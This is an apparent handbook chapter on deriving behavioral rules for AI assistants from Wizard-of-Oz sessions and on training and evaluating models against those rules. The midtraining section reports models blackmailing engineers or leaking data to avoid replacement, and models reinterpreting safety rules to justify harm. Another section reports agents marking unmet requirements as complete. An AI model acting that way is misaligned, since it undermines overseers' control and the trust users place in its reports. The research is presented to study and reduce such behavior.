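The findings about when an assistant should ask, act or wait describe what participants did and wanted. A team has to turn them into rules before it can train a model on them. Two teams could easily write different rules from the same transcripts, so each rule needs a record that lets someone else check how the team arrived at it. The team should also set aside the sessions of its held-out participants for testing.

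### From a transcript to a rule

The work can go in this order:

1. Mark the moments where the assistant had to choose.
2. Code each moment, meaning give it a short label for the kind of choice it was.
3. Write down what happened, and separately what the participant may have needed.
4. Write a rule with a condition and an action.
5. Look for cases that break the rule, and add exceptions.
6. Record the evidence for and against it.

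A moment is worth marking if a competent wizard could reasonably have done something else. Some of these moments are easy to spot because the wizard hesitated or the participant objected, but those when the wizard stayed silent are often missed. The dashboard study left them out of its analysis. A team can correct for this by also marking a random sample of half-minute stretches in which the wizard did nothing.

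Two people should code the moments separately before they compare notes. The share of labels they agree on can be misleading, because some labels will match by chance. Suppose each person labels 100 moments, decides that the assistant should have asked a question in 20 of them, and agrees with the other on 86. If both had assigned labels at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.56. The 14 disagreements are worth reviewing closely, because if two people who know the study can't agree on whether the assistant should have asked a question, a rule about it will probably be unclear to a model as well.

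Teams are most likely to skip the third step. Suppose a parent in the toy kitchen pressed the help button three times in a minute and read each reply aloud word for word. The parent may have been tired, which would call for shorter replies, or may not have known the English words, which would call for easier vocabulary. The parent may also have found that the replies worked, in which case nothing needs to change. Someone who logs this as "parent overwhelmed" has picked one explanation, and whoever writes the rule will not see the others.

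The condition in a rule has to be something the model can detect, and the action has to be something a reader can check in a transcript. When recording the evidence for a rule, the team should count participants rather than examples, since one talkative parent can supply ten of twelve examples. The team should also note whether the rule is based on what people did, what they said they wanted, or the team's own decision.

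### Fourteen principles from 120 problems

A Danish group did much of this in the 1990s for a telephone system that sold domestic airline tickets. *Principles for the Design of Cooperative Spoken Human-Machine Dialogue* (Bernsen, Dybkjær and Dybkjær, 1996) describes seven rounds of Wizard-of-Oz sessions, more than twice as many as the handbook chapter recommends. The 24 users produced 125 dialogues, about seven hours of speech.

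The group had a mechanical way to find where dialogues departed from the plan. It drew the planned dialogue as a graph, with the system's phrases at the nodes and the expected answers on the lines between them. Before each round, the researchers ran the scenarios through the graph, and afterwards they plotted the recorded dialogues onto it. Wherever a dialogue left the graph, they looked for the cause. Nobody could draw such a graph for an open-ended assistant, but a team can still compare each session with the wizard protocol and mark where no rule fitted.

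The sessions yielded 120 examples of trouble between users and the system. Bernsen and colleagues treated each one as a case where the system had broken a principle of cooperative conversation, and worked out 14 such principles. They then compared these with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which describe how people cooperate in conversation, for example by being brief and avoiding ambiguity. The maxims were a subset of the principles. Dybkjær, Bernsen and Dybkjær (1996) point out in *Grice Incorporated* that they had developed the principles independently of Grice's theory. The overlap is therefore some evidence that the principles apply to more than booking flights.

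Next, 12 new users held 57 dialogues with the implemented system, though speech recognition was still simulated. The group wrote up each problem as a symptom, a diagnosis and a cure. In one dialogue, a caller interested in discounts asked for a flight at 7:20. The system replied that there was no departure at 7:20 and offered one at 10:50. There was a 7:20 flight, but without the discount. The proposed cure was for the system to tell the caller this and ask whether the time or the discount mattered more.

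Almost all of the 119 design problems in this test fitted the existing principles. The group added only three, which brought the final list to 24 principles, 13 general and 11 specific. Two of the additions require the system to ask for clarification, one when the user's input is inconsistent and the other when it is ambiguous. The wizard sessions had contained few examples of either, because the researchers had not simulated that kind of exchange. The 125 dialogues had therefore produced no specific rule about ambiguous requests, which are among the first things assistant designers now worry about. Running more sessions won't supply a rule for a behavior that the wizard protocol leaves out.

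The third addition came from a change in coding. The system told callers to say "change" to correct something, but many used a full sentence, which the system usually misunderstood or failed to understand. The researchers first coded these cases as user errors. They later decided that many people could not follow the instruction in the middle of a conversation, and recoded the cases as design problems. They added that a system must make sure people can do what it requires. A team today should be just as suspicious of any moment it has labeled "user error", since it may stop investigating there without writing a rule.

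The coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because a principle as broad as "be relevant" can cover many problems. Bernsen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not used the principles systematically in designing the system, so the test could show how much the list covered but not whether it helped anyone design a better system. They also suspected that a designer who received only the list might not know how to use it, so they proposed adding a justification and plenty of example violations to each principle. Both additions are still useful in a behavioral specification.

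### Turvy, an apprentice with limits

*Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz* (Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander, 1993) describes Turvy, a simulated agent that people could teach to do repetitive text editing, such as reformatting a bibliography. The user showed Turvy what to do and gave spoken hints, and a researcher hidden behind a screen did the learning. According to *Watch What I Do*, a book on programming by demonstration, the team wanted to refine and test its ideas before implementing them. Turvy behaved somewhat like a human apprentice but had only primitive background knowledge and a limited understanding of language.

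Those limits made the sessions useful to a programmer. Maulsby and colleagues first wrote a formal description of what they thought a program could infer from an example, and the wizard tried to stay within it. They found that users invented similar commands for teaching the agent and picked up its language by copying how it spoke. Users did not point out the important features of an example unless the agent prompted them.

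The last finding can go almost directly into a specification. If someone shows the agent one example and it could generalize in several ways, the agent should ask which feature matters, because the user probably won't volunteer it. Maulsby later built a real learning system, Cima, that drew on this work. The Turvy team rightly concluded that a designer learns a great deal by being the wizard, but this also means the designer has grown attached to some of the answers before writing the rules. Having someone who never played the wizard read the rules is an easy precaution.

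The team could write a formal model of Turvy's abilities because it planned to build the learner itself. Nobody has such a model for a language model that has not yet been post-trained. The nearest substitute is to compare a current model's decisions with the wizard's.

### How people turn reactions into rules

Participants can also write rules themselves. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) first watched eight professionals at a large technology company write rules for chatbots of their choice. The participants struggled to explain what bothered them about a reply and then to turn that into an instruction. Their rules worked better when they specified both what should happen and when.

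The eight wrote 79 rules. Some applied to every reply, such as a 20-word limit. Others applied only under certain conditions, which could depend on the whole conversation, the user's last message, or what the chatbot was about to do. For example, one rule was that the chatbot should avoid bullet points whenever it listed suggestions.

Petridis and colleagues then built ConstitutionMaker, a tool that shows three possible replies at a time. The user can praise, criticize or rewrite any of them, and a language model turns the reaction into a rule. Fourteen people spent 20 minutes with this tool and 20 minutes with a plainer version that showed one reply at a time and had them write the rules themselves. They averaged 6.78 rules per chatbot with the full tool and 4.42 with the plainer one. They also found the full tool less mentally demanding, and 12 of the 14 preferred it.

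More rules are not necessarily better ones, and the researchers had encouraged everyone to write at least ten. No outside users tried the finished chatbots, so the results depend on the rule writers' opinions of their own rules. The model also supplied the reasons behind many of the rules. Of the 95 written with the full tool, 40 began with praise for a reply, and in 37 of those the person had picked a reason that the model suggested. People who criticized a reply gave their own reason in 20 of 28 cases. A team that uses such a tool should ask for the participant's reason before showing suggestions. Otherwise the specification may record reasons the model generated for praising its own replies.

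With the plainer version, people mostly wrote rules to stop the chatbot from doing something wrong. One explained that the chatbot didn't need a rule for something it already did right. That is reasonable if the model will stay the same, but risky before post-training, because the training may remove good behavior that no rule covers and no test checks.

The participants' mistakes are a useful checklist for anyone writing rules:

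| Fault | What a participant wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague | "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences." | The participant wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals; vague rules like this often changed nothing |
| Too narrow | "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." | The chatbot asked about the budget and nothing else |
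| In conflict | One rule for at least ten recommendations, another for exactly one | The chatbot alternated between the two |

The narrow rule came from a session in which the chatbot gathered information about the trip without being instructed to, and the participant praised it for asking about money. The rule mentioned money but left out the broader practice of gathering information. One participant thought it would be better to finish a conversation as a user before analyzing it as a designer. A Wizard-of-Oz study works this way because the participant is busy with the task and the team reads the transcript later.

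### One rule from start to finish

The Apple study supplies a good starting point. One participant accepted a guess when the possible outcomes differed little but not when they were completely different products, while others wanted the agent to ask. A first rule might be:

> If a request has more than one reasonable meaning and the results would differ little, choose the likeliest meaning. Otherwise, ask.

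This rule can fail when a user asks the assistant to book the 9:15 train to York. Two tickets match at nearly the same price, but only the slightly more expensive one is refundable. The results seem to differ little, so the assistant buys the cheaper ticket. Then the user's meeting moves, and they can't get their money back.

The rule also fails in the other direction, by making the assistant ask questions it doesn't need to. Maps of Springfield, Illinois, and Springfield, Massachusetts, have almost nothing in common, so the assistant asks a user who wants a map of Springfield which one they mean. But anyone who knows the town would see at once that a map was wrong and could correct it by naming the state.

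The first rule should depend on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause, but it depends on how similar the options are. If *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *C* the trouble a wrong guess causes and *Q* the trouble of answering a question, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *C* is greater than *Q*. Suppose a question takes the user 10 seconds to answer and the guess is wrong one time in five. A wrong map takes 5 seconds to correct, so guessing wastes an average of one second. A wrong ticket takes half an hour to sort out, so guessing wastes an average of six minutes, even before counting the fare.

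If the user doesn't notice a wrong guess at first, *C* also includes everything that happens before they find out. But nobody measured these quantities in the sessions, and a model that is confidently wrong will put *p* too low. A workable rule should rely on things that are easier to check, such as whether the user will see the choice and can undo it:

> When a request has more than one reasonable meaning:
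>
> 1. If something the user has told you or shared with you shows which one they mean, use it.
> 2. If not, and the user will see your choice and can undo it at once without loss, choose the most likely meaning and say in the reply which one you chose.
> 3. Otherwise, ask one short question before acting.
> 4. If the user has told you to choose, choose within the limits they set.

Cheng and colleagues list three sources of ambiguity, which are a user's own mistake, a missing detail, and several items on the screen that match the request. They note that these may need different treatment. The revised rule handles the last two fairly well. A mistake is harder, because the likeliest meaning may be something the user didn't type. One of the test situations should therefore contain a mistake:

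| Situation | What the rule requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for Saturday's weather in Springfield. The calendar they have shared shows a hotel in Springfield, Illinois, that night. | Give the forecast and name the state | Asking which Springfield |
| The user says "open the budget", and two files have that name. | Open the more recent one and mention its date | Asking first, or opening it without comment |
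| The user wants a table for Friday the 12th, but the 12th is a Thursday. The restaurant charges people who don't show up. | Ask which day before booking | Booking either day |
| The user asks for any black ink that fits their printer, for up to £20, and adds "don't ask me". Four brands fit. | Buy one that fits | Asking which brand |

In three of the four rows, an unnecessary question is a failure. Without tests like these, a model that asks about everything would seem to follow the rule perfectly. The train ticket belongs in the file as a counterexample, but it would be a weak test because the team revised the rule to fit it.

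The record that goes with the rule might read:

In sessions with 20 people at one company, at least one person accepted a guess between similar outcomes and rejected one between different products, which supports the rule. At least one person wanted no guesses at all, which is evidence against it. The sessions didn't test whether people notice when the reply names a guess, or how they feel about the fifth question in ten minutes. Part 4 and the weight given to undoing a choice were the team's own decisions.

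The record shows how little of the rule came from the sessions. The sessions showed that people distinguish between kinds of guess, and the team worked out most of the rest by reasoning about invented cases. This is normal, but a reader who saw only the finished rule might assume that 20 people had endorsed it.

### When users want different things

When participants disagree, the team should first look for a condition that explains why. In the Apple study, the consequences of a wrong guess were part of the explanation. If people want different things in the same situation, a setting may resolve the disagreement. The people who tried SpotMe, for example, chose different limits on its initiative. Many users never open a settings page, so the team still has to choose a default.

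A vote among the participants is a bad way to choose the default. If 11 of 20 people prefer that the assistant ask, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all users who would agree runs from about 34 to 74 percent, even if the 20 are a random sample. A better method is to compare what each group loses under the other's default. An unwanted question takes a few seconds of the user's time, while an unwanted purchase may lose them money. The team should also check who is in the group that doesn't get its preferred default. For example, long written explanations might suit most parents in the toy kitchen but exclude those who read English slowly.

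Rules can also conflict, like the two about recommendations. Petridis and colleagues suggest having a language model compare the rules in pairs. Forty rules make 780 pairs, which a model can easily check but a person would find tedious. This check will miss some conflicts that appear only in particular cases. For example, a reply can usually follow both "keep replies short" and "mention any cancellation fee", but not when a fare has six different fees. The team needs an order of priority for such cases and a test situation for each conflict it knows about.

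### What participants cannot settle

Part 4 of the worked rule lets users tell the assistant not to ask questions. Suppose a user with two Sams in their contacts says, "Text Sam that the biopsy results are back, and don't ask me anything." The user can choose to risk inconvenience to themselves, but if the results are their mother's, texting the wrong Sam would reveal information about her health. Part 4 needs an exception for choices that could harm someone else.

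The team can include that exception even if no participant asked for it. If all 20 had found the extra question annoying, the team would have learned something about how to word it, but nothing about whether the mother's privacy matters, because she was not in the study. In the toy kitchen, the other person is the child at the table. The parent uses the assistant and may want ten quiet minutes, but the child has to live with what the assistant suggests.

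The sessions also contain few requests that an assistant should refuse, because people who know that researchers will read every word rarely ask for help with a crime. Recruiting people who would ask wouldn't help much, because a request can be popular and still be wrong to grant. Limits on dangerous help also depend on facts that users can't supply, such as how much an answer would add to what a poisoner could find in a library.

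Like the rules for rare emergencies, these rules have to come from outside the sessions, for example from the law, professional standards or a decision that a named person at the company takes responsibility for. The evidence record should identify that source. Otherwise, someone editing the specification later may delete a safety rule because no session supports it.

Wizard-of-Oz sessions can still improve how the assistant carries out such a rule. A wizard can refuse a staged request, and the team can see whether the participant understands why, gives up, or rewords the request until the wizard accepts it. The sessions can also show which people with legitimate needs a refusal would hurt. For example, a nurse may ask about a lethal dose to avoid giving one, and a team that never watches a nurse use the assistant may not think of this case.

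The public has a fair claim to some say in what a widely used assistant refuses to do. That is a reason to consult a broad sample of people, including those who never use the product but may be affected by it, rather than twenty users with a task to finish.

### How published behavior documents compare

The large developers' documents cover far more situations than one product team would, and they deal mostly with matters that user sessions can't settle. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, is closest in form to the worked rule. Many of its principles come with sample requests and with better and worse replies. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and in most cases to attempt the task and state any assumptions. This favors guessing more than the revised rule does, which suits a chatbot whose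 user can read the answer and object better than it suits an agent that buys train tickets. OpenAI also settles many conflicts by rank, placing its own rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible replies to contested requests, and that it had changed parts of the Model Spec as a result. Such comparisons show which replies people approve of when they read them, but not what people would do after receiving one in the middle of a task.

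Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, explaining its reasons at length and relying mainly on the model's judgment, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. It also asks Claude to consider the interests of people Claude isn't working for. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. In a separate experiment in 2023, the company had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, then trained a test model on the result.

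Neither document links individual rules to observed sessions as the evidence record above does. Both companies have far more usage data than a Wizard-of-Oz study could collect, and they may well have used it. Outsiders who think a rule is wrong can argue with its reasoning, but they can't tell whether users' behavior ever supported it.

Microsoft's draft is the closest of the three to a specification written before training. It is 37 pages long and is intended to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). When the draft appeared in September 2026, Microsoft had not yet used it in training (THE Journal,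 *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on the draft with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). A consultation collects opinions about the text from people who choose to respond, who often have a professional interest in it. It can expose a missing or unfair principle, but few respondents can predict how they would react to the behavior itself.

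Microsoft's draft says a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company could test how users respond to this before it trains anything, by having a wizard stop halfway through a booking and explain which rule prevents it from continuing. Some participants would probably accept the explanation. Others might finish the booking themselves in a way that is riskier than what the assistant declined to do, and Microsoft would want to know that before it settled the wording.

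## Training on the rules and testing the model against them

Once the team has settled on its rules, it can use the study in four ways:

1. The wizard's transcripts can serve as demonstrations for the model to imitate.
2. The rules can serve as criteria for grading the model's draft responses.
3. The rules can serve as text that the model studies, so that it can reason from them in situations no example covers.
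4. The recorded situations can serve as tests.

Suppose a participant says "open the budget" when two files have that name, and the wizard opens the more recent one and mentions its date. The team can train the model to imitate this exchange and give it the reason for mentioning the date, which is that the user can then correct a wrong guess. A grader can check whether the model's other responses identify the chosen file. But the team can't also use this exchange as a test, because the model may have memorized the answer. Tests should use only the held-out participants' sessions, since requests from the same person tend to resemble each other.

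### Training on what people wrote

Researchers used Wizard-of-Oz transcripts as training data before modern chatbots. For *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected 10,438 typed conversations from 1,249 crowdworkers about hotels, trains, restaurants and other services in Cambridge. Software built each user's goal from a template, such as finding a four-star hotel in the center with free wifi. The wizard entered the user's requests in a web form, searched a database and wrote a reply. Several workers could take turns in the same conversation, each reading the earlier messages first.

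This produced plenty of data but little information about what tourists want, because the people playing users "were asked to want to achieve a certain goal" (Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol, 2020, *Where is the context?*). The wizards also chose their own responses, so a model could be trained on different ways of handling the same request and learn a mixture of them.

In *STAR*, Mosig, Mehri and Kober (2020) tried to make wizards more consistent by giving them explicit rules. Each of 24 tasks, such as booking a doctor's appointment, had a flow chart showing what to ask next, and the software suggested standard replies. During the conversation, users received messages telling them to change their mind, make small talk, or react to news that a pipe had burst at their hotel.

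In 91 percent of the conversations about a single task, the wizard began by asking questions in the right order. But when a user started with the second piece of information on the chart, the wizard often asked for the third instead of going back to the first. A team that trains on transcripts should therefore check each wizard turn against the finished rules and correct or remove any turn that breaks them.

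OpenAI trained its early assistants on demonstrations written by people, without first running a study of users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rank responses for InstructGPT. The demonstration set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about 85 percent of the time.

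Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, much like holding out participants. They found that contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. But the customers who wrote the prompts did not judge the answers, so the test measured what contractors thought those customers would want.

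For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. Unlike the wizard in a Wizard-of-Oz study, a trainer who plays both sides doesn't have to find out what the user means. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant, when ideally it would have asked. The company did not attribute this to how it collected the conversations, but they can't have contained many real misunderstandings.

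OpenAI also described a problem with any human demonstration. The best answer depends on the information the model has, but demonstrators answer from their own knowledge. A wizard who grew up in York may confidently explain which station entrance is closest to the taxis. A model trained to imitate this answer may learn to sound equally confident about stations it has no information about. It is safer to train on the wizard's decisions, such as when to ask a question, and to have the model look up the facts.

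### Training on the rules themselves

A demonstration shows what to do but often not why. Opening the newer budget file fits a rule about choices the user can undo, but it also fits a rule of always picking the newest file. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed how written explanations can settle such questions. The researchers had two copies of a small model read documents about the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. When asked about other subjects, the first copy favored cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

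Li and colleagues then tried this on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking confidential data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from across the industry had sometimes blackmailed engineers in similar fictional scenarios. In Li and colleagues' tests, training first on text about the rules and then on ordinary conversations reduced harmful behavior from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. A version of deliberative alignment, which trains a model on examples of reasoning about the rules before answering, reduced it to 48 and 14 percent. With much more training data, deliberative alignment did about as well as the first method on the second model.

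They also compared ways of writing the rules. Adding reasons to five bare rules improved behavior, and so did adding more detailed rules. Reasons worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harming someone. For one model, the rate of this fault fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with reasons and to 12 percent with more detailed rules. A team that has recorded why it wrote each rule should therefore include those reasons in the training material.

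Explanations are a poor substitute for examples, though. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a charter of seven rules for choosing which ship to send on a trading run. They trained models on text about all seven rules, then on examples of only five. The models fully followed those five. The larger of two models followed the other two rules in 53 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent for a version trained without the text about the charter. For the smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. A team should demonstrate every rule it cares about, including those for emergencies that never arose in its sessions.

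A few contrary examples can also make a model much less likely to follow its charter. In another experiment, every training example was consistent with both following the charter and maximizing profit. A model that had read the charter later chose the ship the charter favored 90 percent of the time when the two goals conflicted. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favor profit, the rate fell to 13 percent, though the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as readily when asked.

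A wizard's occasional lapses could have a similar effect if the other transcripts don't show which rule the wizard was following. The team can reduce this risk by including many situations where the intended rule and the obvious alternative lead to different actions.

Baines and colleagues caution that large AI companies may have better unpublished methods. But OpenAI's early results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* were also discouraging. The effects of such documents tended to disappear after the model trained on reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI behavior.

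### Looking for gaps and contradictions

Before training a model, a team can look for faults in the rules by having several existing models respond to difficult situations. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 300,000 requests that brought two values into conflict. In one request, someone about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

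Twelve models responded, including five from OpenAI. Three of the twelve, including one of OpenAI's, also judged whether the OpenAI responses followed the company's Model Spec. Where the five disagreed most, the judges faulted all five in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. Some of these cases exposed contradictions, such as one between assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information.

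In other cases, the rules were too loose. All five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe. The judges passed every response. A team that wants refusals to include such suggestions has to write that into the rule.

Looking at where models disagree is an easy way to decide which cases to read first, but disagreement doesn't prove that a rule is faulty, since some of the models may just be badly trained. A team that already uses a model to compare its rules in pairs could also have it write a few such situations for each pair.

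The team should read the disputed cases itself, because the judges disagree. The three judges in this study faulted 48.1, 36.5 and 35.5 percent of the same 5,000 responses. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed a response because nothing in it was false, while another considered it inaccurate because of its omissions. A sample answer in the specification would settle that dispute better than another sentence about accuracy.

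Researchers also test finished models against their developers' published documents. *SpecEval* (2025) used one model to write prompts for each statement in a specification and another to judge the responses. Across 16 models from six developers, it found inconsistencies of up to 20 percent, even when the developer's own model was the judge.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested models in longer conversations designed to pressure them. It divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. The violation rate fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7 percent for GPT-4o to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.2. The results do not show whether training on the specifications caused the improvement. Newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

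OpenAI's collection of test prompts covers every part of the Model Spec that concerns text, but only thinly and with simple everyday requests. Some violations are also hard to detect from outside. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that users may not recognize that a model has manipulated them. Wizard-of-Oz sessions can't make such violations easier to detect, but they supply test situations in which a real person was trying to get something done.

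### Comparing the wizard with the trained model

An audit can show how often a model breaks a rule, but not whether a person would find the same rule easier to follow. A team that has a wizard can test this by having the wizard follow the rule too.

The team should run the sessions with held-out participants last, with the wizard following the finished rules. It then collects every moment when a particular rule applied. The trained model receives the conversation up to each of these moments, along with anything else the wizard could see, and writes a reply. Two judges then assess the wizard's reply and the model's in random order, without knowing which is which.

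It is difficult to hide from the judges whether a reply came from the model or the wizard, because the model will probably write more. Someone who isn't judging can first reduce each reply to the decision it contains, such as "asked which day" or "booked Friday". After judging, the judges should guess which replies came from the model. If they are right much more than half the time, they may have judged the source instead of the decision.

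The judges should assess separately whether the reply followed the rule and whether it would have served the participant. The test can also usefully include replies from the model before post-training, with the rules in its instructions. If those replies are just as good, the training was unnecessary.

Suppose the rule is to ask before acting whenever the user couldn't undo a wrong choice without loss. Across 40 situations, the wizard follows it in 36 (90 percent) and the model in 27 (67.5 percent). The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 77 to 96 percent for the wizard and from 52 to 80 percent for the model. They overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the difference is due to chance. Since both faced the same situations, the team can compare them case by case:

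| | Model followed the rule | Model broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard followed the rule | 24 | 12 |
| Wizard broke the rule | 3 | 1 |

Only the wizard followed the rule in 12 situations, and only the model did in 3. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. The model is probably worse than the wizard at following the rule, though the team can't say by how much. The evidence is weaker if many of the situations came from the same few participants. The team should also run each situation several times, because a model can respond differently each time. But this only measures the model's consistency and doesn't make up for having few situations.

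The model is only continuing conversations that the wizard began, so the final test should still be live. New people should use the model without anyone intervening, as in Kelley's last six sessions.

### Finding out why the model failed

The model's 13 failures could have several causes, and more training would fix only some of them. The team can go through them one at a time, changing one thing about the situation and running it again. The results might look like this:

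| What the team finds | Number of cases | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges first disagreed about whether the rule applied, as with a table the user could cancel free of charge until noon | 4 of 13 failures | Unclear rule | Define "undo" and add this case as an example |
| The model overlooked a cancellation fee on the web page, but asked once the team put the fee in the conversation | 6 of 13 failures | Missing ability | Have software find the fee, or make the model ask before every booking |
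| The model mentioned the fee and could restate the rule, but booked anyway | 3 of 13 failures | Training that didn't work | Add demonstrations, or have software block the booking until the user confirms |
| The model asked as it should, but the participant would rather have risked a £2 deposit | 9 of 27 successes | Mistaken need | Change the rule |

Asking a model to restate a rule it has broken shows whether it knew the rule. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) asks models at the end of a conversation to repeat the constraints they were given, and uses the answers to calculate a "knows-but-violates" rate. The models in the trading experiment would also have passed a quiz on the charter while choosing the wrong ship, so reciting a rule correctly is no evidence that training has worked.

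A mistaken need is the easiest cause to miss, because it appears in situations where the model followed the rule. A model that followed this rule in all 40 situations would have annoyed even more people. The team should check whether participants made the same complaint about the wizard. If they did, the rule is probably wrong. If they complained only about the model, the problem may be how it asks. For example, it may write three paragraphs where the wizard typed "It's £2 if you cancel. OK?"

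Even then, the participant's annoyance isn't conclusive, because someone who would happily risk £2 in a session may feel differently after losing several deposits in a month. A sensible revision would let users set an amount below which the assistant needn't ask.

### When people ask for transparency

The Apple participants wanted to see what the agent was doing. A team could easily turn that into a rule that the agent must list its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a list, which they call a trace, helps people catch mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

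In the first study, people worked with the real agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

The other two studies were only partly Wizard-of-Oz, because the agent's runs were real recordings but the researchers wrote the summaries by hand. In the second study, people caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so this is only a rough comparison. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

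In the third study, the researchers compared the full trace alone with a new interface that showed the trace and the list together. Each person checked four answers with each version, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Trace alone | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

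The reported figures imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and that the small gain in correct judgments came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface. But people who missed an error were more confident in the agent's answer when they had used the new interface. The size of that difference is very uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the standardized difference runs from 0.01 (practically nothing) to 1.88 (very large).

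The check marks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers marked each requirement according to the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a green check. This was a good choice for a simulation, because software that summarizes the same account could easily repeat the error.

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had better results with a different kind of transparency. Thirty people did arithmetic while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet and deliberately made two errors in each column of 16. An average of 2.5 errors remained per session with an ordinary chat window, 2.3 with a small text summary that stayed on the screen, and 1.3 with Sidekick. Sidekick added a color that changed when the agent ran into trouble, a small picture of the agent's screen, and a spoken replay of its recent actions.

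People did not check on the agent significantly more often or for longer with Sidekick, and they reported similar trust in all three versions. The text summary also had a color, but it never changed, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". Sidekick combined several features and paused the agent after repeated errors, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The wrong scores were also much easier to check than an estimated ticket price, because the correct scores were in a table on the same screen.

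A request for transparency is good evidence that people want to be able to catch mistakes, but poor evidence about which display would let them. For an agent that works in the background, a better first draft than "list your steps" might be:

> When you finish, start with anything you could not find and anything you assumed. Mark a requirement as met only if you can link to the evidence. If several attempts in a row fail, change the status color and pause.

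The team can test this by planting errors, as Chang and colleagues did, and counting how many people catch them. It should also record how confident people are when they miss one. If a display makes people more confident without helping them catch more errors, the team should drop it, even if everyone likes it.

### The nearest thing to a complete case

STAR comes closest to covering the whole sequence, from simulation to rules to a trained and tested language model. Mosig and colleagues trained two early language models on the wizards' conversations, with and without the flow charts as extra input, and tested them on conversations not used in training.

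On familiar tasks, the flow charts slightly lowered the score for predicting the wizard's next action, from 73.3 to 71.1 out of 100. They helped with writing replies in conversations that combined several tasks, raising the score for getting details such as times right from 60.8 to 76.4. On tasks that were missing from the training data, the score for predicting the next action was only 36.5 without the charts and 36.8 with them. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are weak evidence of how well one would follow a flow chart today.

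STAR also used a different order. The researchers wrote the flow charts before the sessions, so they did not learn the rules from users. The users had assigned tasks. The test measured how well the trained models agreed with the recorded wizards, and no new users tried the models.

SpotMe and PAPEL went from wizard sessions to working systems without training a model on the rules, and Senft's robot learned from a human supervisor without written rules. None of these projects completed all four steps: using a simulation to find out what people needed, writing rules from it, training a language model on those rules, and testing the result with new users. A company may have done all of this without publishing it.
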